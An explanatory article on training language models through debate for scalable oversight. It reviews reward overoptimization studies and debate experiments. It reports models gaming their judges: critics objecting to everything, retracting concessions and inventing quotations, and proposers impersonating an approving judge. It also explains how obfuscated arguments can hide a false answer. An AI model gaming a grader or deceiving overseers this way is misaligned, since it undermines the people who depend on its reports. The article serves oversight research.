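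Random errors in an answer key make a real gain in accuracy look smaller. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, a true gain of d points appears as d × (1 − 2q), so with 10% of the labels wrong, a 5-point gain looks like 4 points. BigCodeBench's errors did more harm because they weren't random. A critic can win by pointing out that a correct program will fail a faulty test, so debate draws attention to the tasks where the answer key is wrong.

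Even an accurate answer key can miss gaps in the reasoning. In one of the team's mathematics debates, the critic accepted a crucial step without a proof, but the final number happened to be right, so the critic's approval would be scored as correct under the key. Partly for this reason, the researchers excluded mathematics from their main experiments before adding it in the later post, so the mathematics rows in the results deserve less weight than the others.

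### Ways around it

Researchers could measure progress on fuzzy tasks with a stronger judge that is not used in training. The model gets no reward for fooling this judge, so if the training judge's scores rise and the stronger judge's don't, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge is affordable because it only has to grade a sample. Researchers could first test it on mathematics or code, where they can check whether it ranks trained models in the same order as the answer key.

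The weakness is that both judges may give high scores to the same bad answers. If models of every size score confident writing higher, the stronger judge will also give high scores to a model that has learned to sound confident. A developer training its most capable model may not have a stronger judge. It could give an existing judge more time, more tools, or answers from human experts. But if that judge is much better than the one used in training, the developer needs a reason not to train on its verdicts. The results with the stronger Qwen judge suggest that training on them might remove most of debate's advantage.

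*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure and proposes the agent score difference, which is the score a model earns by arguing for the true answer minus its score for arguing for a false one. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the difference is 0.3, and the model gains by telling the truth. The difference is closer to what matters in training, where the reward determines which behaviour the model learns. But researchers still have to know which answer is true to calculate it, so it doesn't help with fuzzy tasks.

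Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate, a developer have experts label a sample of the actual task, check whether the critic beats the judge, and use debate only if it does. If the experts agree on the labels, the developer can decide whether to use debate on its own task without settling whether debate works on fuzzy tasks in general. The sample would have to be fairly large, though. With 120 logic puzzles, the Gemini pair's gain of 14 points had a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 23 points. With a sample of that size, a developer could detect a similar gain on research plans but would probably miss a gain of 2 points, which is about what debate added to accuracy in DeepMind's training runs.

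## What happened when models were trained to win debates?

Best-of-N sampling puts only mild pressure on a judge. Reinforcement learning selects for the judge's approval thousands of times and updates the model each time, so the model can learn behaviors that would rarely appear in a small sample. Since 2023, researchers at Anthropic, New York University, MATS and Google DeepMind have trained models to win debates. The models got better at winning, but whether they also gave more correct answers and whether the judge stayed reliable depended on the judge and on what the critic could do without being penalized.

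### How reward can rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is heavily optimised against an imperfect grader. Having people rate the huge number of answers involved would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's scores, which they called gold scores, as the measure of true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on the large one's preferences, then optimised GPT-3 models against the small ones.

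At first, the small model's score and the gold score rose together. Later, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization, which is reward hacking as it appears in the two scores.

They also found formulas for the gold curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have drifted from the original model's. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score changes by d(α − βd), where α reflects how quickly quality improves at first and β how quickly the grader's errors reduce that improvement. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. With reinforcement learning, the change is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

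Random errors in the grader wouldn't normally make quality fall. If half the variation in a grader's scores is noise, picking high-scoring answers should still improve quality by about half as much as the scores indicate. For quality to drop, the model must usually have found answers that the grader consistently overrates. Larger reward models and more preference data improved the gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting point, a common safeguard in RLHF, had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

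These were small models by today's standards, and no people took part. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used newer models, including a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and describes the same danger that performance can level off or get worse beyond a certain amount of optimisation.

Some evidence of reward hacking is weaker than it first appeared. Wen and colleagues found that training made a model's wrong answers about long passages more convincing to people. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the researchers had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. The re-examination reran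 only one version of the experiment, with a newer model and some minor fixes, and the reward hacking disappeared. Debate experiments therefore have to give the model a real opportunity to improve and track accuracy separately from reward.

### Anthropic trains the judge as well

In Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiments with Claude 2, the judge read one argument for each of two answers about a story it couldn't see. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the reward for each argument was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer. If the judge put 75% on answer A and 25% on answer B, the reward for A's argument was ln(0.75/0.25), or about +1.1, and the reward for B's was −1.1. At 95% to 5%, the rewards would be +2.9 and −2.9.

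Radhakrishnan rated the debaters with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and their ratings rose with training. But a given judge didn't become clearly more accurate as the debaters became more skilful. The judge's accuracy rose to 77.7% over 50 steps in which Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. A second judge that was given the same questions and answers without any arguments stayed at about 67% on new questions, so the main judge had learned something about weighing arguments. This shows that an answer key can make a judge better at reading debates, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a judge's verdicts can make debaters more accurate when there is no answer key.

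The experiment that would have addressed this was only planned. Radhakrishnan wanted to train debaters and a judge on tasks with known answers, freeze the judge, and then train new debaters on an unfamiliar task. If the frozen judge gave increasingly reliable answers on that task, a developer could hope for the same on fuzzy tasks. Radhakrishnan's debaters could also only quote the story, whereas the debaters Bowman described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* would back their claims with scientific papers or with code that the judge could run.

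### New York University keeps the judge fixed

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against a fixed judge. In a preliminary update, the NYU Alignment Research Group reported that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but that this also happened when the two sides had never trained to beat each other. These early debates had only one turn. The full study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), added a second turn in which each debater could reply.

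The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which initially sided with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier studies until its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, which first learned to imitate debate transcripts from people and GPT-4.

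Arnesen and colleagues then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Ordinary DPO is based only on which output is better, but their variant also uses the size of the difference. If one speech leads to an average judge confidence of 70% and an alternative leads to 50%, the formula turns the gap of 0.2 into a target preference of 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × 0.2)), or about 80%. A gap of only 0.02 gives a target of 53%, so the model learns little from a near tie.

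Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, even though neither the judge nor the debaters were rewarded for accuracy. There was no such gain from training consultants, which try to persuade the judge unopposed.

The comparison with stronger baselines suggests where debate's advantage came from. The table gives the judge's average accuracy across all stages of training.

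| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat the single consultant by 9 points, but 7 of those points required only that the judge see a case for each answer, even if neither side read the other's arguments. The judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as after longer ones. Arnesen and colleagues therefore found little evidence that refutation mattered, although it is central to the 2018 argument for debate.

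Competition seemed to change what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start, while consultants quoted less and kept repeating themselves. The debaters' skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. Debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that consultants had learned to exploit quirks of their own judge.

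DPO doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that performance under methods of this type rises and then falls, much as it does under reinforcement learning. Arnesen and colleagues ran only two rounds, so they may have stopped before performance fell. Their judge was also more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. A developer worried about future systems needs to know what happens when the judge is less capable than the debaters.

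### Accuracy rises while the judge gets worse

The experiments at Anthropic and New York University assigned each debater an answer, so they could show whether the judge picked the right side, but not whether training made a model answer correctly more often. Lennie Wells and Joan Velja let the model choose its own answer in their 2026 project at MATS. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, solved competition mathematics problems, a copy of it criticised the solutions, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. In one format, the critic wrote a single objection. In a longer format, the solver replied and the critic had the last word.

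Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than consultancy but worse than RLVR. When Qwen judged copies of itself, the methods were hard to tell apart because Qwen could recognise almost every wrong solution before training began.

After about 50 training steps in the longer format, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much worse, and it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It had also learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

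The proposer kept improving under such a judge because the training algorithm compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so the model can still learn from low rewards. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn more on average than wrong ones, even though most of them lose. The proposer would stop learning from this difference only if the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

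Each method was run only once, with a single random seed, so some of the differences could be chance. Wells and Velja had also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and they hadn't tested a critic that stays fixed during training. They describe the results as signs of life and make no claim about which method is better.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why Wells and Velja limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to solve familiar problems in fewer tokens.

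### Google DeepMind compares debate with an ordinary model grader

For their own experiment, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and didn't need to restrict the model. They used half of the problems for training and half for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so the judge was weaker than the model, as the researchers wanted.

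The table shows the highest accuracy that each method reached on problems outside the training set.

| What set the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, reading only the solution (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| The judge, after one critique (debate) | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| The answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate raised the model's accuracy from 72.63% to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 points. Replacing the judge with the answer key would have raised it to 77.30%, a gain of 4.67 points. Debate therefore achieved about 45% of that larger gain, which is the "performance gap recovered" that Kenton and colleagues report. The model's wrong answers fell from 27.4 to 25.3 per 100 problems.

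The percentage of the gap recovered is less certain than the 2-point gain, because the RLVR ceiling comes from a single run. If RLVR's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, 75.85%, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If it were one point higher than measured, debate would have recovered 37%. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. They sampled several answers to each question and counted them as independent, although a hard question tends to produce several wrong answers. The four debate runs also used different word limits and prompts, while the three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds.

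The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less informative. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer. On a mathematics task, a developer can use the answer key to find the most accurate checkpoint and keep it. Nobody can identify that checkpoint on a fuzzy task, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that has to be stopped in time.

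Debate did take longer to reach that result. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and the proposer had to share each training batch with the critic.

### What the proposer and the critic learned

Without an opponent, the proposer learned to add remarks to its own solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, and these remarks were always approving. They appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

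In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, always on top, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary finishes the eighth letter before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter always arrives next and is typed first, and got 128. But the secretary may have typed that letter already, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon, and the right answer is 704. The proposer also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws". Bob is the critic's name, but this run had no critic. The judge found the reasoning sound and voted for the solution.

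With a real critic, the proposer stopped doing this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. Some of the critic's objections were the kind the researchers had hoped for. In one debate, the proposer claimed that the minimum value of an expression was about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers meeting the problem's conditions could give that value. The critic was right (the true minimum is about 15.97), and the judge rejected the solution.

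The critic also raised trivial objections, for example that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. In most runs it was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it became just as adversarial as a critic that was prompted to attack, because the critic loses its reward when it concedes a correct solution.

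Kenton and colleagues matched each proposer and critic with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent to see when the players stopped learning. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about 40%. After that, neither got consistently better against the other.

To test whether the critic could have done more, they ran a separate experiment in which they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones when it was rewarded for its own verdict on the solution, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So the model could learn to recognise mistakes faster than it could learn to convince this judge of them. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict. If they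 are right, a better critic alone wouldn't do much to improve the best results debate could reach.

### A weaker judge and a dishonest proposer

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They compared showing it the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal. Each added turn kept the judge reliable for longer and led to higher accuracy. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with one critique. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, presumably because one critique was already enough to keep it reliable.

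This is encouraging for a method meant to help weak supervisors, but the debates were not high quality. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer used capital letters in its rebuttals and accused the critic of bad faith. The extra turn still helped, and the judge, in its short replies, paid more attention to the mathematics.

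In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with a normal prompt.

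RLAIF without a critic also overcame the instruction, so this isn't an advantage of debate over an ordinary grader. Debate's advantage was again that the judge stayed more reliable afterwards. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy still improved by about as much as before.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test. A model that follows a bad instruction isn't pursuing a goal of its own, and solving the problem was the easier way to earn the reward. The experiment didn't test a model that had acquired a deceptive goal during earlier training, which might behave well only while training lasted.

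### Cheaper alternatives, and a critic with no word limit

Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, in the hope that a correct solution would expose the faults in a wrong one. The model learned to hack this judge even faster than the ordinary one, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, possibly because the formatting rules diverted effort from the mathematics. Preliminary debates in which the players could agree on a draw also did no better than RLAIF.

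Debate also failed in early runs that had no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. That left the proposer with almost nothing to learn from, and Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy collapse. In the MATS experiment, accuracy had held up even though the critic hacked the judge, probably because the judge still accepted correct solutions somewhat more often than wrong ones.

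Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. At 150 words the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debaters will hack the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit does this, but it also cuts off a critic that needs space to explain a subtle error, so better restraints would have to come from the debate's rules and rewards. In an October 2026 review of this research, Carro and colleagues still describe the exploitation of judges as an open challenge.

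### Does the critic have to train?

A developer that already grades answers with a model could add a second model instructed to criticise them. Training the critic as well is harder, because the developer then has to balance two players and stop the critic from hacking the judge. DeepMind's results suggest that training the critic is necessary, while Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment suggests that it may not be.

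Kenton and colleagues report only briefly that frozen critics did no better than RLAIF in preliminary experiments, and they give no figures. They called the frozen critics through an API, so these models may have differed from the trained critic in ability as well as in training. A fair comparison would use a frozen copy of the model the trained critic started from.

Arcadia Alignment's experiment applied much less optimization pressure than a training run does. One measure of that pressure is KL divergence, which for best-of-N sampling is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 1.4 for the best of 10 and 2.0 for the best of 20, the most Arcadia Alignment used. Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, to trace their curves. Arcadia Alignment replies that its selection was strong enough to make the proposer hack the judge on programming questions.

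Another difference, besides the number of samples, is that Arcadia Alignment selects among answers to one question at a time, so it can't observe a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on all the others. If a model impersonates the judge in one answer out of 10,000, a sample of 50 answers has only a 0.5% chance of containing an example. A long training run would eventually produce the trick, reward it, and make it more common. In DeepMind's RLAIF runs, it spread to almost every solution.

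Such tricks may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, RLVR's improvements generalized much less well, but the ability to win over the judge suffered much less. A judge often has the same weakness across questions, while each mathematics problem needs its own solution. A best-of-N experiment would miss most of this effect, so it probably underestimates how hard the critic's task is during training.

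That still doesn't show that the critic has to keep learning. DeepMind's critic stopped making clear progress after about a quarter of training, yet the judge remained stable long afterwards. Perhaps a developer could train a critic once, freeze it and reuse it. Alternatively, the two players may have kept adjusting to each other in ways that comparisons between neighbouring versions didn't detect.

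Researchers could settle the matter by training the same proposer against a frozen copy of the starting model, a critic frozen partway through training, and a critic that trains throughout, with several runs of each. For now, DeepMind's conclusion deserves somewhat more weight because it comes from actual training. But the finding is preliminary, so a developer would want to repeat it before choosing between the two designs.

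### Why mathematics may not carry over

All the trained debaters worked on questions with a right answer, about either a story or mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether the benefits transfer to tasks where correctness can't be verified.

Their judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help, and it could often check an objection by redoing a step, for example to see whether an equation has only one real root. It would lose this advantage on a fuzzy task. If a critic says that a research plan overlooks the most likely explanation, a judge may have little to go on except how plausible the objection sounds, and training would then reward the critic for sounding plausible. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in such cases.

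The word limit may also suit mathematics better than other fields, because one wrong step can invalidate a solution and a critic can often identify it in a sentence. Explaining why an experiment's control group is unsuitable could take several paragraphs about how the researchers recruited the participants. A developer might then have to choose between a limit too short for some good objections and one long enough for the critic to overwhelm the judge.

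In one respect, though, the mathematics task was harder than a fuzzy one might be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. So even after the critic had exposed a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the whole problem before voting. On a task graded on the quality of the reasoning, the judge could mark the solution down for the flaw. This would be closer to the original idea of debate, in which the judge only has to settle one small point.

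## How should debaters be rewarded so that winning means being right?

A debater earns its reward by persuading the judge, and the rules of the debate determine how often it can do that without being right. In the game DeepMind used, the critic receives 1 minus the proposer's reward, so the critic benefits from raising false objections if the judge sometimes believes them.

### When a false objection pays

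Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If the critic accepts a right answer, the judge still rejects it 5% of the time. If the critic objects calmly, the judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. More forceful objections raise both rates. These figures are hypothetical.

In 100 debates over 30 wrong answers and 70 right ones, a critic wins 80% of the time when it objects to a wrong answer, 20% when it objects to a right one, and 5% when it concedes a right one. An honest critic objects only to the wrong answers and wins 27.5 debates (30 × 80% + 70 × 5%). A critic that objects to everything wins 38 (30 × 80% + 70 × 20%).

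| Critic's behaviour | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Critic's average reward | Proposer's extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only to wrong answers | 5% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Objects to everything, calmly | 20% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Objects to everything, forcefully | 60% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Objects to everything, overwhelmingly | 95% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

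The critic gets more reward on average from a false objection than from a concession if the objection makes the judge reject a right answer more often than a concession would, which here means more than 5% of the time. Lying would therefore earn the critic more even if the judge recognized nine out of ten false objections.

The last column shows the reward difference the proposer learns from when the algorithm compares several attempts at the same question. If half the attempts are right, a right answer scores 0.375 above average against the honest critic and 0.15 above it against the forceful one. The proposer is therefore still rewarded for being right even when it loses most of its debates. Against the overwhelming critic, a right answer scores only 0.015 above average. With eight judge votes per debate, chance typically moves its reward by about 0.08, so the proposer would learn very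 slowly. This is roughly what happened in DeepMind's early runs without a word limit, where accuracy collapsed.

Each row of the table is better for the critic than the row above it, but worse for the proposer's training. Optimisation shifts the game toward the lower rows unless the rules or the judge prevent it.

### Paying the critic to concede

A developer could give the critic a fixed reward for conceding, so that it would object only when it expected a higher reward from objecting. With calm objections, any reward for conceding between 0.20 and 0.80 makes honesty the best strategy for a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones. With forceful objections, the reward has to be between 0.60 and 0.90, and with overwhelming ones between 0.95 and 0.98. The workable range narrows as the critic becomes more persuasive, and to find it the developer needs to know how often the judge accepts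 false objections, which is hard to measure on a fuzzy task. If the reward is too high, the critic concedes everything and the proposer has no opponent.

This is a mixed-sum reward, meaning the players' interests conflict in some outcomes but not others. The closest published evidence isn't encouraging. Allowing draws didn't help in DeepMind's preliminary debates, and the critic that was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved slowly. That critic had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. No known published training run has compared mixed-sum and zero-sum rewards directly.

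Instructions shape a debater's behavior less than rewards do. Besides the "Honest Broker" prompt, Kenton and colleagues tried one that told the critic never to call a solution correct. If the critic found no mistake, it was supposed to point out the part the judge should check most carefully. A critic that followed this prompt would have been adversarial without lying. But training produced the same trivial objections under both prompts, because the reward was the same.

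### One answer or two?

If researchers assign each debater an answer, they know which side is right and can measure the judge's accuracy. But one debater then has to argue for something false. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a fifth of the debates reward the false side, so the model gets practice at deceiving the judge. Training also can't improve the model's answers, because the model doesn't choose them. Letting debaters choose their answers avoids both problems.

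Two debaters who are free to choose their answers may choose the same one. They then have only details to argue about, but a zero-sum reward still makes one of them lose. If one model proposes an answer and the other must criticise it, a dispute is guaranteed, but the critic also has an incentive to object to everything.

Rewarding debaters is harder when both answers are wrong. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that researchers had done too little work on which answer to reward in this case so that training still improves the model. Suppose a town needs 100 hospital beds. One debater uses a sound method but makes an arithmetic mistake and says 80. The other guesses 95. Rewarding the closer number teaches guessing, but rewarding the better method favors the answer that would leave more patients without a bed. The instruction to pick the true answer doesn't help here, so the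 developer has to decide which to reinforce.

When there is only one proposal, the judge can reject it if it is wrong. But the problem returns when the training algorithm compares attempts. Suppose all four attempts at a question are wrong and earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.15, so the update makes the last attempt more likely. This is useful if that attempt got closest to a solution, but harmful if it scored higher only because its mistake was harder to see. On difficult questions, where most attempts fail, a developer would often be training on differences like these.

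### The last word

In the longer MATS debates, the critic spoke last and learned to withdraw its earlier concession when the proposer could no longer reply. Letting the proposer speak last would prevent this, but the proposer could then make a false claim that the critic couldn't answer. Simultaneous closing statements treat both sides equally, but each side can still introduce a new falsehood. Many competitive debating formats deal with this by barring new arguments from the final speeches. A judge may find it easier to recognise a new argument than to decide whether it is true. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes borrowing rules from such competitions to counter gaming.

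The critic also has the advantage of reading the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Closing statements don't affect this advantage. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept some of this imbalance because a solution that survives has met a demanding standard. The difficulty is keeping the critic from winning so often that the proposer stops learning.

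A bonus for the proposer wouldn't restore the balance. Giving every proposer an extra 0.2 would also raise the average by 0.2, so comparisons between attempts would come out the same. The developer has to change what the critic can do or how the judge decides. For example, it could tell the judge to presume that the solution is right, but this helps only if it lowers the rejection rate more for right solutions than for wrong ones. If the presumption cut the rejection rates after forceful objections from 60% to 30% for right solutions and from 90% to 70% for wrong ones, the proposer's extra reward for being right would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. If it cut them to 40% and 60% instead, the extra reward would fall to 0.20.

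DeepMind instead limited the length of critiques with a penalty proportional to the number of excess words. This fix has the best evidence of any, because it prevented collapse in actual training runs, but it cuts short true objections as well as false ones.

### Fines for false objections

A penalty for false objections addresses the incentive more directly, but someone has to identify them. Suppose the judge does, and catches 40% of false objections. In the forceful case, a false objection earns 0.60 and a concession earns 0.05, so the penalty must exceed 0.55 / 0.4, or about 1.4, for conceding to earn more on average.

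A true objection to a subtle mistake may be hard for the judge to follow. If the judge accepts it 30% of the time and flags it as spurious 30% of the time, a penalty of 1.4 gives the critic an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the critic does better by staying silent. A penalty large enough to deter false objections would therefore also suppress the true ones for which debate is most needed. Letting the proposer report spurious critiques doesn't avoid this, because the proposer would gain by reporting every critique, including the true ones.

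Penalties work better for offences that a program can detect. When DeepMind weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Software could compare each quotation with the text and penalise any that don't match, much as genuine quotations were marked in the New York University debates. Michael suggests more generally that the judge accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, with the opponent helping to enforce the rules. This could discourage abuse and obvious evasion, but it would do less to discourage false objections that are polite and well presented.

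### What people did when the rules improved

*Debate update* (2020) describes how Barnes and Christiano fixed the rules of debates between people. When dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers made each side state separate claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim. Some dishonest debaters then combined true claims into a misleading case. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

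Some debaters used a word ambiguously and settled on a meaning only when they saw where the debate was going. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent asks a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. This would be easy to do with language models, but people can't be copied, so for human debaters the researchers proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

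They also found that rewarding the more accurate forecast in each debate encourages overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the correct answer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano replaced the reward for winning with a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If it is false, the dishonest debater loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. On average, the dishonest debater loses 0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.09 per debate. The honest forecast has the better expected score, although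 it still loses most comparisons. To use this rule, a developer would need to know at the end of the debate whether the claim is true, or trust the judge's estimate.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the prime-counting example from 2018, when a total was false, the honest debater could always tell which half of the count was wrong. A dishonest debater can prevent the honest debater from finding the error by splitting its case into claims whose truth neither side can determine.

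Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors and supports this with a test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they found the same pattern in ordinary physics questions, where nothing so obvious showed which side was dishonest.

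Their general recipe for defending a false answer is to pick a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts this claim, asserts that it implies the answer, and then defends each of these two statements in the same way. In their example from formal logic, exactly one of the two statements is false, and after another split, exactly one of four. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, of which one is false. A judge who checks statements at random would have to check about 970 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer could check that many, it could have both sides write out their full arguments and check every step without a debate.

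Honest arguments can look much the same. In one of the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of an honest argument and already had about 30 steps. The largest disagreement over any final step was between one side's probability of about 100% and the other's of 96%. If an argument needs all 30 steps to hold, and each is independent and 96% likely to be right, the argument has only a 29% chance of being right. The dishonest debater can concede that every step is very likely and still reject the conclusion, and the judge would have to be unreasonably precise about each step to tell who is right.

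An expert might reply that the false argument feels wrong, but that feeling may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, and the expert can't show the judge all of that experience. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

This was a small project with human debaters, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden mistakes. It does show that the strategy works in plain language as well as in cryptography. Rewarding debaters for winning could therefore teach them the strategy, though the project doesn't show how often a trained model would learn it. UK AISI's safety case requires a solution to this problem.

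### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in 2023) avoids hidden flaws by making the proposer write out every step. The critic reads them all and names one that is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. An honest critic can find the mistake because the argument is no longer than the proposer could write. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs work roughly in proportion to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

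People often disagree about a step, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would agree the study has a clear flaw. If the critic disputes this, the developer asks a sample of people, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. In this version the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

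The guarantee holds only under demanding assumptions. A person with enough time must be able to check the complete argument, which rules out answers that a model reaches by intuition it can't put into words. The debaters must predict human judgements accurately, and small errors in those judgements must not affect the conclusion too much. For example, changing one answer in a large survey barely affects the average, but it can reverse whether the number of "yes" answers is odd.

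A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. The paper measures a problem's sensitivity to errors by a number K. If K is 1, its formula gives about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. Constants in proofs of this kind are often loose, and a practical version would have to use much rougher estimates.

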